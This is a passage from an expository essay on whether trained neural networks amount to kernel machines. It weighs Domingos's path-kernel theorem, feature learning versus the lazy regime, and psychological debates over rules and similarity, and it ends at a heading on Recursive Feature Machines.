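One can also build a kernel from a trained network by taking dot products of the lists of numbers it produces just before its last layer. In the three-weight network that started small, this list has one entry, $w\cdot x$, and after training the kernel is $x_1x_1'$. The kernel no longer depends on the irrelevant input, and the same kernel machine now correctly answers 1 for (1, −1).

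Similarity in a learned feature space comes from the data and the task, and nobody can write it down before training. After training, one can freeze it and use it like a hand-designed kernel.

Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, did this with the "after-kernel", the tangent kernel at the network's final weights. They trained networks with one layer of 64 units on 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, where the answer depended on only one direction in the input space. Then they discarded the network's output and fitted a kernel machine to the same examples using the after-kernel. At its best setting, the kernel machine had a lower error on new cases than the network in every version of the experiment. A tangent kernel that they trained directly did even better, about as well as Recursive Feature Machines, which are kernel machines that learn their own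 similarity measure. Several earlier groups they cite also found that the after-kernel often matches or beats its network.

The after-kernel can at least match the network. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that if the last layer only takes a weighted sum, the gradient of the output with respect to that layer's weights is the layer's input, so some weighting of the tangent features reproduces the network's output exactly. They also trained a small network to tell points on a ring from points in a disc inside it. A linear classifier failed on the raw coordinates but scored 100% on the tangent features, which came from a network that had already learned to separate the two classes.

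### Domingos's theorem

Domingos's theorem covers any model whose output changes smoothly with its weights, provided the training steps are very small. It does not require infinite width or lazy training.

1. With tiny steps, gradient descent becomes a continuous motion, $dw/dt=-\nabla L(w)$, where L is the total loss.
2. The output y on a query x then changes at the rate $\sum_j (\partial y/\partial w_j)(dw_j/dt)$, summed over the weights.
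3. The total loss is a sum over training examples, so its derivative with respect to $w_j$ is $\sum_i \ell'_i\,(\partial y_i/\partial w_j)$, where $y_i$ is the current output on example i.
4. Substituting this and changing the order of the sums gives $dy/dt=-\sum_i \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)$, where $K_t$ is the tangent kernel at time t.
5. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives the final output, $y(x)=y_0(x)-\sum_i\int \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$, where $y_0$ is the untrained model.
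6. To make this look like a kernel machine, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by $\int K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$, which he calls the path kernel, $K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i)$.

The result is

$$y(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i)+y_0(x),\qquad a_i(x)=-\frac{\int \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}{\int K_t(x,x_i)\,dt}$$

The mathematics is sound and fairly elementary. The problem is that the coefficient $a_i$ depends on the query x, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof. It is the average error signal on example i, weighted by how similar x and $x_i$ were at each point in training, so two queries that resembled the example at different times get different coefficients.

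For example, a network's output on one training example might be 1 too low during the first of two equal stages of training and 0.2 too low during the second.

| Query | $K_t$ in stage 1 | $K_t$ in stage 2 | Path kernel | Contribution to output | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | undefined |

Queries A and B have the same path-kernel similarity to the example, but the example adds twice as much to the answer for A as for B. Query C has zero similarity to the example and still receives 0.8 from it. Neither result is possible in an ordinary kernel machine, because its coefficients are the same for every query and an example with zero similarity contributes nothing.

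If $K_t$ never changes, it cancels out of the fraction, and the coefficient is the average of the error signal, whatever the query. This happens exactly in linear models and approximately in lazy training. So when the kernel is fixed, the theorem gives a true kernel machine, apart from the term $y_0(x)$. When the network learns features, the coefficients can depend on the query, and the result is a kernel machine only in a looser sense.

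### Attempts to repair the theorem

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) defines a kernel machine more strictly. The kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite (which guarantees a feature space), the coefficients must not depend on the query, and b must be a constant. Domingos's formula does not meet the conditions on the coefficients and b.

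One could leave out step 6 and move the error signal into the kernel. Domingos mentions this version, in which every coefficient is −1. But only the stored example, not the query, has an error signal, so the resulting kernel is generally not a symmetric measure of similarity.

*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) offers a variant whose coefficients are constant as long as the error on each training example keeps the same sign throughout training. The size of the error goes into the kernel, so the same asymmetry returns. Bell and colleagues also object that the condition doesn't guarantee a proper kernel. The variant's constant term still depends on the query.

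Bell and colleagues then derive an exact formula for networks and training steps of ordinary size. It expresses the trained network as a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step. They can merge these into a single machine if the derivative of the loss stays constant during training. This holds for the usual classification loss if the conversion to log-probabilities counts as part of the network. They also set the last layer's weights to zero at the start, which makes b a constant.

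This is a kernel machine by the strict definition, but its kernel is unusual in two ways. It treats a training example differently from a new input with identical contents, because the gradients for training examples stay fixed within a step and those for new inputs don't. It also still contains information about how wrong the network was at each moment, because the gradient of a log-probability shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident of the right answer.

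Courtois and colleagues show that with ordinary steps, the error in Domingos's formula grows at most like the sum of the squared step sizes. In their ring-and-disc experiment, with 10,000 steps of 0.01, that sum is 1, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee a good approximation. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps would halve the sum. Bell and colleagues measured the error directly and found it significant at step sizes used in practice.

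Courtois and colleagues could not derive a version of the theorem for Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight. Bell and colleagues say their construction extends to stochastic gradient descent and adaptive step sizes, but leave open whether it extends to higher-order methods.

### What is left of "kernel machine"

Courtois and colleagues give perhaps the clearest statement of what remains after these objections. At each moment in training, the *rate of change* of the network's output is exactly a kernel machine. The finished network is the sum of these changes, each with its own kernel. The formula is still useful because anyone who records the training run can use it to calculate how much each example contributed to a given answer.

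The blog post *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) uses the term in this wide sense, describing models as kernel machines with a fixed tangent kernel in the lazy regime and an "evolving path kernel" elsewhere. This usage is legitimate, but it makes "kernel machine" cover practically everything that gradient descent produces, and the limits of the taxi program with its Gaussian kernel don't carry over. In one of their small classification problems, Bell and colleagues found high confidence in regions far from any training point, where a Gaussian kernel would have fallen to nearly zero.

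The path kernel also can't be used to predict a network's outputs before training. Computing it requires the weights at every stage of training, and anyone who has those can run the trained network instead.

Courtois and colleagues tested whether the theorem limits what a network can learn. In one task, the input was a row of 64 positions with two marks, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between the marks. Distance between rows doesn't help much, because rows at the same distance from a given row can have different answers. They trained a small network with plain gradient descent on 1,024 examples, and it answered correctly on all 2,016 possible inputs. The theorem applies to this network, but it would also apply to one that had failed the task.

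They nevertheless agree with Domingos that networks interpolate between known cases, mainly because of results from a larger network that filled in the outlines of shapes. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 99.8% on shapes like those in training, but by only 51% on one much more complicated shape. This is good evidence that the network's ability to generalize is limited, but weak evidence that the theorem explains the limit, because the network was trained with an optimizer related to Adam, to which their version of the theorem doesn't apply.

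### Tasks that separate fixed kernels from feature learning

Some tasks are hard for every fixed kernel. Sparse parity is a clear example. The input is 40 numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the answer is the product of three of them. The learner isn't told which three, so the target could be any of 9,880 functions, one for each possible triple.

The product of any two of these targets averages to zero over all inputs, so as vectors they point in 9,880 perpendicular directions. Ignoring any final nonlinearity, a kernel machine with n stored inputs can only output combinations of the n functions $K(\cdot,x_i)$ and a constant. If the kernel is fixed, those functions are the same whichever triple is correct. They span at most n useful directions, so they can capture at most n/9,880 of a target on average. With 1,000 examples, the average squared error is at least about 90% of the error from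 always answering 0.

The task is difficult only because the three relevant positions are unknown. It would be trivial for a kernel that depended only on the numbers in those positions, because there are eight patterns of three signs, and about 22 random examples are enough, on average, to see each pattern at least once.

The argument doesn't prove that gradient descent finds them. Parity is hard for gradient descent because knowing two of the three numbers gives no hint about the answer. Experiments by Courtois and colleagues on a related task, running parity, suggest that learning can depend heavily on the architecture and the starting point. For each position in a row of 128, the network had to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. They designed an architecture that could solve this exactly. With enough channels, trained on 10,000 rows containing ten 1s each, it reached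 an error of about one in ten million on rows with twenty 1s. With fewer channels it failed unless it started very close to the solution, and a small change to the architecture stopped it from learning at any width. They did not run a fixed kernel for comparison, and the network's success depended heavily on how they designed it.

Feature learning provably helps on a smoother kind of task. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, study tasks where the input has a large number d of random coordinates and the answer is a curved function of a single hidden direction. They let the number of examples n and the network's width grow in proportion to d. In this setting, known results show that kernels built from random starting weights, including the tangent kernel, can learn only the linear part of the target. If the curve is the S-shaped error function,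 these kernels miss about 9% of the target's variance, and a larger ratio n/d doesn't recover it.

Ba and colleagues then take one gradient step on the first layer and fit the second layer to fresh data. The step adds a single dominant direction to the first layer's weights, which lines up with the hidden direction. A small step improves predictions but not beyond the limit for fixed kernels, which a large step can exceed. For the error function (erf), a large step makes the remaining prediction error shrink in proportion to d/n. The researchers warn that this advantage appears only for particular combinations of target and network nonlinearity.

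Chizat and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units on inputs with 100 coordinates. When they divided the learner's output by √m, where m is its width, training was lazy and the error on new inputs rose as the learner got wider. When they divided by m instead, the error stayed close to zero.

### How far real networks are from the fixed-kernel regime

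Theorems about wide networks would matter more for the debate if practical networks behaved like the networks the theorems describe. Chizat and colleagues tested whether they do on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained two image-recognition networks both normally and in the lazy regime.

| Model | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| VGG-11, normal training | 89.7% |
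| VGG-11, lazy | 61.7% |
| ResNet, normal training | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 56.7% |
| Best fixed-feature method they cite | 84.2% |

The lazy networks also reached only 61% and 55% on their training images, so part of the gap comes from a failure to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to a badly conditioned optimisation problem, and note that another group got 77.4% from a linearised network designed to avoid it. The fair comparison is probably between good fixed features, at about 84%, and ordinary training, at about 90%. A gap remains, but it is much smaller than the one between lazy and normal versions of the same network.

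More recent work mostly points the same way. According to *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025), the standard derivation requires special scaling factors, an infinitely small learning rate, unlimited training time and weights that stay near their starting values, as well as infinite width. No practical network meets all of these conditions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit and that their effective kernel moves towards the target function. This can greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the starting kernel suits the task badly. It says that even an infinitely wide network may be lazy or not, depending on how its width relates to the starting scale and the learning rate.

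*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that a simplified version of attention moves further from its tangent kernel as it gets wider, the opposite of what one would expect from the infinite-width theory. The paper also cites a result that the theory applies only to networks whose width exceeds their depth by orders of magnitude, a condition that practical architectures don't meet.

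*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel of a vision transformer (a transformer that processes pictures) on ten training points over 800 passes through the data. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 passes and was practically constant after about 200. The paper presents this as confirmation that the kernel stabilises quickly. It does, but a lazy network's kernel would hardly have changed even in the early passes. Here the early passes produced the kernel that governs the rest of training, and nobody could have written it down beforehand. Ten points is a tiny sample, understandably, because the gradient for every input has one entry per weight, so the calculation takes a lot of computation for large models.

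*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual picture, arguing that meaningful features can be defined even in the lazy regime and that they evolve during training. Jacot and colleagues had already remarked that as layers widen, each unit changes less while the units' collective change remains significant, which lets the lower layers contribute to learning. "Lazy" may therefore be an unfair name. But one can still compute the kernel in that regime before seeing the data, which a deflationary account needs in order to predict failures in advance.

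## Whether similarity explains anything once it can be freely adjusted

If someone can choose any similarity measure, and can look at the answers while choosing, they can describe any behaviour as comparison with stored cases, even the behaviour of a system that works everything out from a rule. This is the triviality argument, and it threatens both sides of the dispute, because a description that fits every system can't show whether a particular one is limited or capable.

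### Turning any rule into a similarity measure

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater give a short version of the argument. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, take any rule R that assigns an output to each input and define a dissimilarity D from it:

$$D(x,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } R(x)=R(y)\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose R sorts whole numbers into prime and not prime, and a nearest-neighbour program stores two cases, 7 (prime) and 8 (not prime). The dissimilarity D between 101 and 7 is 0, and between 101 and 8 it is 1, so the program copies the answer for 7 and is right. It will be right about every other whole number too. But to compute D(101, 7), it has to work out whether 101 is prime, which already answers the question.

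This construction needs at least one stored case for every possible output. The taxi program has receipts for 8, 14 and 23 euros, so a ride that ought to cost 17 euros would match none of them. A kernel machine doesn't have this restriction. Take any function f and define

$$K(x,x')=f(x)\,f(x')$$

This is a legitimate kernel, because the sum $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jf(x_i)f(x_j)$ equals $\big(\sum_i c_if(x_i)\big)^2$ and so is never negative. Its feature space is a single line, on which each input x sits at the position f(x). Now store one case $x_0$ for which f is not zero, and give it the coefficient $1/f(x_0)$. The machine's output is

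$$\frac{1}{f(x_0)}\,K(x,x_0)=f(x)$$

With the tariff f(x) = 5 + 3x and the 3 km receipt, the kernel is K(x, 3) = 14(5 + 3x). Fitting the machine to this single receipt gives the coefficient 14/K(3, 3) = 14/196 = 1/14. The machine then predicts fares of 17 euros for 4 km and 65 euros for 20 km, both correct. The 6 km receipt would give the same predictions. This kernel contains the whole tariff, whereas the product kernel used earlier assumed only that fares rise linearly and left the price per kilometre and the fixed charge to the coefficients.

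An output-defined kernel is a similarity measure built from the outputs it is supposed to explain. Such a kernel exists for every function, so the claim that a model compares inputs with stored cases predicts nothing by itself.

Real theories can also make identical predictions, with no trick involved. Hahn and Chater discuss a rule of thumb that classifies an invented animal as a "builder" if it has at least two of three features (long legs, an angular body, spots). One could instead compare each animal with a typical builder, which has all three features, and accept any that shares at least two. A one-layer network could add 1 for each feature and respond when the total reaches 2. All three methods give the same answer for every animal.

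### Goodman's objection and the ugly duckling

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already made a more general complaint, in an essay that psychologists usually cite from 1972. In its French translation, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020), he says it is incomplete to call two things similar without saying in which respect, just as it is incomplete to say that something moves without saying relative to what. In an example from *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993), Mary says that John is similar to Bill, and nobody knows what she means until she adds that both are avid chess players.

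Goodman thinks that naming the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant, a problem he thinks motion doesn't have. "John and Bill are similar in being chess players" just means that both are chess players. He asks how a mark must resemble other a's to be an a, and finds no better answer than that all a's are alike in being a's. The prime-number measure has the same form, since it makes 101 similar to 7 in being prime.

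Counting the properties two things share does not help either, because every pair shares the same number if, as Goodman allows, any class of things counts as a property. In a universe of three objects, any two share exactly two properties, namely membership of the class containing just those two and membership of the class containing all three. With n objects there are $2^n-1$ non-empty classes, and any two objects share $2^{n-2}$ of them.

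Satosi Watanabe published a closely related result in 1969, the ugly duckling theorem. If birds are either white or grey and either long-necked or short-necked, there are four kinds of bird and 15 non-empty classes of these kinds. Each class counts as a property, including "white" and "white or long-necked, but not both". Any two different kinds share four properties, because four classes contain them both, depending on which of the other two kinds are included. A white, long-necked swan therefore has as many properties in common with a grey, short-necked duckling as with a white, short-necked bird.

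As a kernel, this count gives 4 for any two different kinds and 8 for two birds of the same kind. Given a bird of a kind it has not stored, a smoother with that kernel would predict the unweighted average of all its stored birds. To do better, it has to give "white" more weight than "white or long-necked, but not both". Counting provides no basis for that weighting, so it has to come from a designer or from training.

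Goodman considers judging similarity by important properties only, but importance depends on who is comparing and why. A passer-by at an airport may sort luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the owners care about where each bag is going. Goodman also imagines three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, which looks just like water, and one of water dyed bright red. The first two seem more similar, but a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together.

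Medin and colleagues take this critique seriously but think that reducing "similar" to "identical with respect to property X" leaves out how properties combine. Most similarity judgements involve several properties. Suppose a new item has three relevant properties. Category A contains one stored case that matches it on all three and one that matches on none. Category B contains two cases that each match on two. Counting matches gives 3 for A and 4 for B, so the item goes to B. But if each mismatch multiplies the similarity by 0.3, A scores 1 + 0.027 and B scores 0.3 + 0.3, so the item goes to A. Both calculations use the same properties and differ only in how they combine them. Medin and colleagues report evidence that people combine properties multiplicatively when they categorise, which corresponds to similarity falling exponentially with distance.

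So the redundancy objection works when there is a single yes-or-no property. When there are several, an appeal to similarity also involves a claim about how they combine in the system, and that claim can be false.

### What counts as comparing with a stored case

Hahn and Chater think the distinction between rules and similarity survives the triviality argument if it is defined by how a system uses what it has stored. Their example is a new animal that is large, brown and furry, has teeth and barks. A system might store the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog", which the animal either satisfies or doesn't. It might instead store descriptions of past animals, all about as detailed as the description of the new one, and pick the one that fits best. The two systems differ in whether the match is strict or partial and in whether the stored item is more abstract than the new one, and these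 two differences allow four combinations.

| | Stored item more abstract than the new one | Stored item equally specific |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | Rule | Memory bank, which handles only cases already stored |
| Partial match | Prototype in the form of a list of typical features | Similarity to past cases |

Block's conversation machine is a memory bank in this scheme because it looks up exact matches. The same stored item can serve as a rule or as a case for comparison. People use "monkeys like bananas" as a rule when they infer that a particular monkey likes bananas, and as a case for comparison when they guess that gorillas do too.

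They then ask what makes a partial match a *similarity*, and find three criteria in people's rather vague intuitions. Similarity depends on shared properties, comes in degrees, and is greatest when the two items are identical. The measure D meets none of these criteria, because it uses a single property, has no intermediate values, and gives its top score to any two items with the same output, even if they are not identical.

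The output-defined kernel for the taxi fares also fails, because the 3 km ride scores 196 with itself but 14 × 23 = 322 with the 6 km ride. If we rescale the kernel so that every item scores 1 with itself, it gives 1 when two outputs have the same sign and −1 when they don't, so it is practically the same as D. But the plain product kernel also lacks the third mark, since the 3 km ride scores 9 with itself and 18 with the 6 km ride. Many kernels that machine-learning researchers call similarity measures are not similarity measures in Hahn and Chater's sense.

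It is also easy to satisfy the marks with a measure that has a rule built into it. Suppose a measure puts 99% of its weight on whether the rule gives two items the same output and 1% on word overlap between their descriptions. It uses more than one property, comes in degrees and, provided that no two different items have exactly the same words, reaches its maximum only for identical items. A nearest-neighbour program with this measure will give the rule's answer every time, as long as there is a stored case for each output.

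*Similarity and rules* sets a further condition that is more effective. The system must contain representations of the stored items and must actually match the new item to them. Planets move in accordance with Newton's laws without consulting them, whereas a motorist who stops at a red light does so partly because she knows the traffic rules. In the same way, rocks of similar shape make similar splashes, but nothing compares the rocks. Hahn and Chater say that similarity explains nothing if it is only inferred afterwards from the fact that two items got the same treatment. The 99% measure can still meet this condition if a program really works that way, but examining the program would show that it applies the rule first. The condition concerns a system's mechanism rather than its answers, and the three descriptions of the builder rule give different mechanisms. Systems that give identical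 answers can still differ in how they learn, how easily they can be modified and how they behave when the input is noisy.

### Networks that store no cases

On this account, back-propagation networks, the standard neural networks of the time, are neither rule-based nor similarity-based. They store weights rather than past inputs, and Hahn and Chater deny that the network matches its input to those weights, because activation passes through as a complicated function of both. Similar inputs do tend to produce similar outputs, but this doesn't require the network to compare them, just as similar rocks make similar splashes without being compared.

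This conclusion bears on Domingos's theorem. Even where his formula is accurate, no step of the running network matches the input to a training example, so by this standard the network only behaves as if it were comparing them. Someone could object that the weights store the training examples in some compressed form, but Hahn and Chater would presumably also want evidence that the network matches inputs against them. They concede that a list of weights can act as a prototype in certain other networks, which first bring all inputs to a standard length. The conclusion doesn't apply to attention, which does compare one stored vector with another.

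In their scheme, a stored item counts as abstract if it is less detailed than the new item, regardless of how far it is from raw perception. A system can compare whole sentences by their logical form and still be similarity-based. This makes a common kind of evidence for rule learning much weaker than it looks. In artificial grammar experiments, people memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them too. They do slightly better than chance even when the new strings use a different set of letters. They may have learned the rules, but they could also have stored the old strings in a form that ignores which letters were used.

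A model could compare cases by their abstract features, so finding such features inside it doesn't show that it uses rules, and finding that it compares cases doesn't show that it works on surface features.

Hahn and Chater regard extrapolation as better evidence. People who have learned to press a button longer for larger shapes will, when shown a shape larger than any before, hold the button longer than they ever have. A model that copies the answer of the nearest stored case can't do this, for the same reason that the taxi smoother couldn't predict more than 23 euros. Hahn and Chater take such extrapolation as strong evidence against similarity-based models but not as evidence for rules, because a very simple network with a linear output would also extrapolate. So does the kernel machine with the product kernel. Its kernel lacks the third mark, so it isn't a counterexample to their claim,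 but it shows how much the force of this evidence depends on what one calls similarity.

### Fitting the measure on some cases and testing it on others

Once training is over, a learned kernel escapes the triviality argument, provided that nobody adjusts it again after seeing the test answers. Training shapes the kernel using correct answers, but only those for the training cases. The output-defined kernel f(x)f(x') needs the correct output for the new item itself, so a machine that uses it can't be wrong. A learned kernel compares the new item with the old ones using the item's contents and whatever training has settled, so it may group the item with the wrong cases. For example, a program might learn from a hundred taxi receipts that the fare depends on the length of the trip and not on the colour of the taxi. If the firm then starts charging double for black taxis, the program will get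 those fares wrong.

Psychologists worked with an adjustable measure of this kind well before the debate about language models. In Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, people store the examples of a category that they have seen and classify a new item by its similarity to all of them. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding Similarity*, give the distance between items i and j as

$$d_{ij}=\Big[\sum_m w_m\,|x_{im}-x_{jm}|^r\Big]^{1/r}$$

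where $x_{im}$ is the position of item i on dimension m (such as colour or size) and the exponent r sets the type of distance. The attention weight $w_m$ says how much that dimension counts. The model usually turns distance into similarity by the formula $e^{-cd}$, where c controls how fast similarity falls off. The probability of answering "A" is then the total similarity to the stored A's divided by the total similarity to all stored items.

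Suppose a person has seen one example of A, a large blue square, and one of B, a small red square. The new item is a large red square, which differs from A in colour and from B in size. Each difference counts as 1, the two weights add up to 1, r = 1 and c = 4.

| Weight on colour | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Probability of answering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.449 | 0.041 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.50 |
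| 0.8 | 0.041 | 0.449 | 0.08 |

A theorist who can choose the weight after seeing the answers can explain almost any of them. A second item, a small blue square, differs from A in size and from B in colour. Whatever the weight, the probabilities of answering A for the two items add up to 1, so a person who answers A for the large red square 92% of the time should do so for the small blue one only 8% of the time. Someone who usually answers A for both would refute this version of the model. A defender could reply that the person's attention shifted between the two items, or that the person likes answering A (the full model allows for such a bias). Each reply adds an adjustable quantity that the defender then has to measure on other items.

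The best evidence for the model, which explains judgements by similarity to stored cases, comes from requiring it to account for several tasks. Hahn and Chater report that Nosofsky fitted it to people's performance in recognising, identifying and categorising the same set of schematic faces. They regard a single account of both categorisation and recognition as strong evidence for the model. The faces were simple and artificial, so the result is weak evidence about how people use concepts such as "negligence".

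With all the weight on colour, the model treats every blue item as an A, whatever its size, and so behaves practically like a rule. *The rules versus similarity distinction* (2005) generalises this into a theory in which a rule is a similarity operation that involves only one or a few of an object's properties. Rules and overall similarity are then the two ends of a continuum. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objects that this turns what was previously seen as a consequence of rule-based or similarity-based processing into its definition. A person who attends only to colour and a person who applies the rule "blue means A" would give the same answers, but their mental processes could still differ.

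### Similarity that changes with the examples

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum goes further and derives changes in similarity from the examples themselves. He showed eight people some numbers under 100 that a hidden computer program accepted, and asked how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 somewhat higher than 9 and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave high ratings to the powers of two and low ratings to nearly everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave high ratings to numbers close to those and lower ratings to numbers farther away.

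Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 hypotheses about the hidden program, each a set of numbers such as the even numbers or the numbers between 15 and 24. If the program picks its n examples at random, a set h that contains them all has the likelihood

$$p(X\mid h)=\frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

where |h| is the size of the set. The model multiplies each likelihood by a prior probability, rescales the results to add up to 1, and rates a new number by the total probability of all the sets that contain it. There are 50 even numbers and six powers of two (from 2 to 64) in the range. A single example such as 16 favours the powers of two by a factor of about 8 before the priors come in, but four examples favour them by a factor of about 4,800. One hypothesis then dominates, and the answers look like a rule. When many overlapping intervals fit about equally well, their average looks like similarity.

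The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that counted only the features the new number shared with all the examples accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the smallest fitting set accounted for 47%. Eight people is a small sample, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses partly by intuition and left two parameters free. But the same few assumptions predict when generalisation will look like similarity and when it will look like a rule, which an arbitrary adjustment for each trial could not do.

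A similarity explanation may depend very little on its stored cases, even if it passes tests on new ones. With the kernel f(x)f(x'), it makes no difference which ride the machine stores, so the cases explain nothing beyond what f explains. With the Gaussian taxi smoother, removing the 3 km receipt substantially changes the predicted fare for 4 km. Removing or swapping cases is therefore a fairly direct way to test whether the comparison with stored cases matters.

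Hahn and Chater describe the same trade-off in law, where judges reason from precedents. The more one knows about which features matter, the less one needs cases. English contract law has had enough cases to settle into clear principles, and precedents now govern only the finer points. In some rapidly developing areas of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), nobody has found adequate principles, so judges still rely mainly on precedents. When the relevant features are unknown, a nearest-neighbour method can need far more cases, since the number it needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant features. A learned kernel that has found the relevant features therefore depends somewhat less on cases, as contract law does compared with those areas of tort law.

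### Pizzas, quarters and independent measures

In a 1989 experiment, Lance Rips asked people to think of a round object three inches across, a size between a quarter (the US 25-cent coin) and a pizza. They tended to judge it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza. The usual explanation is that pizzas vary in size while the mint makes all quarters the same size, so the object could be a pizza but practically couldn't be a quarter.

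The result counts against explaining categories by similarity only because Rips measured similarity separately from categorisation. Medin and colleagues note that psychologists also measure similarity indirectly, for instance by how people categorise new examples. By that measure, the object would count as more similar to a pizza whatever people said about its resemblance to a coin, so the experiment could never have counted against the explanation.

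A defender could save the similarity account by adding "comes in various sizes" to the list of features and giving it a large weight. That may well be correct. But then the knowledge that coins have a standard size explains the answer, and the similarity judgment only reflects that knowledge. In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin had made this objection in general terms, writing that similarity behaves more like a dependent variable than an independent one. They thought a theory needs to explain why people select certain attributes.

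By 1993 Medin, now writing with Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner, thought similarity might still work as an explanation. They granted that similarity is "disturbingly flexible", but argued that its changes often follow a pattern that can be identified independently. Their best example comes from work by Amos Tversky in the 1970s. Asked which country was most similar to Austria, 49% of people chose Sweden and 36% Hungary when the third option was Poland. When the third option was Norway, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. A separate group had sorted the same countries into pairs, putting Austria with Sweden when Poland was present and with Hungary when Norway was. The sorting predicted the shift, so explaining it did not require a new weighting chosen after the fact.

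*Respects for Similarity* proposes that the process of comparing two things fixes many of the respects in which they are judged similar. People match up the parts of the two things, and how they match them affects which features count. Someone comparing England with the United States may think of English football, remember that the Americans have also played in a World Cup, and count that as a similarity. When they introduce this framework, Medin and colleagues say that it goes beyond the data available so far, and they then describe new experiments and other evidence that support it. They also admit that nobody has a credible account of which features people attend to when they compare abstract concepts such as the United States and Canada. This matters here because most of the disputed competences of language models are closer to comparing countries than to comparing coloured squares.

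Goldstone then reassessed the evidence in *The role of similarity in categorization* (1994) and concluded that the objections have merit, but that similarity can be constrained and sophisticated enough to explain many categories at least in part. Tenenbaum cites *Similarity and Symbols in Human Thinking*, a 1998 collection edited by Steven Sloman and Rips, for the increasingly common view that thinking combines rules with similarity. *Similarity and rules* ends close to this view, arguing that neither rules nor similarity alone can give a viable account of cognition.

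Hahn, Chater and Richardson (2003) try to answer the charge of vagueness with a more explicit measure. In *Similarity as transformation*, they propose that two things are similar if a short series of steps turns the mental representation of one into that of the other. The sequence 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 is close to 2 4 6 8 10 12 14 16, since doubling every number is enough. It is further from 3 5 7 9 11 13 15 17, which takes two steps, doubling and adding one. They think the best reply to the critics is successful explanations that use explicit measures. The measure can still be adjusted, because it depends on which steps the mind can take, and Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive science can't yet specify these in detail.

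### What adjustable similarity meant for human concepts

Goodman criticised similarity as an explanation, as did Murphy and Medin, but none of these critics concluded that people lack concepts. When people turned out to weigh features differently depending on the task, the context and what they know, critics took this as a reason to study that knowledge. The deflationary use of similarity in psychology belongs more to behaviourism, which explained behaviour by learned associations between stimuli and responses. Since no stimulus is ever exactly the same twice, behaviourists needed similarity to explain how a learned response carries over to new stimuli.

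Work on expertise shows why appealing to flexible similarity doesn't deflate competence the way appealing to fixed similarity does. In 1981 Michelene Chi and colleagues asked novices and experts to sort physics problems. Novices tended to group them by surface features and experts by the underlying principles. Both groups were sorting by similarity in some sense, but the experts' similarity judgements depend on much of what they know about physics, so describing their sorting as similarity-based doesn't diminish their competence.

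Psychologists started from people who clearly had the concepts and asked how those concepts work. With a language model, the competence itself is in dispute, so the human case can't settle the question in the model's favour, but it does show that relying on similarity is compatible with expertise. In the physics experiment, researchers could tell experts from novices only because they looked at which problems each group put together.

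## Kernel machines that learn their own similarity measure

Even if two programs store the same cases and follow the same matching rule, one can get every new case right while the other gets every one wrong. Addition modulo 5 is about the smallest example.

### Five stored sums under two measures

Adding modulo 5 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. The numbers 0 to 4 form 25 ordered pairs. Suppose a nearest-neighbour program stores (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3) and (0,4) with their answers, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and must predict the answers for the other 20.

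Under the first similarity measure, two pairs are close if they share an addend in the same position. Then (3,4) is closest to (0,4), so the program outputs 4. In general it outputs b for (a,b), which is wrong for all 20 new pairs because a is never 0 in them.

The new measure places each pair on a circle at the angle 2π(a+b)/5, or 72° for each unit of a + b, and counts two pairs as close if their angles are close. The pair (3,4) lands at 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°. The stored pair (0,2) is also at 144°, so the program answers 2. With this measure it gets all 20 right.

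The cases and the rule are the same as before, so neither can be doing the adding. The program adds when it computes the angle, and sums that differ by a multiple of 5 land on the same point of the circle. The stored cases attach an answer to each of the five points. If we delete (0,2), the program gets (1,1), (2,0), (3,4) and (4,3) wrong. If we relabel the five answers Monday to Friday, it names weekdays just as reliably.

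In this example a person wrote a + b into the similarity measure, so that person deserves the credit for the addition. It would be more interesting if a program found such a measure from examples.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

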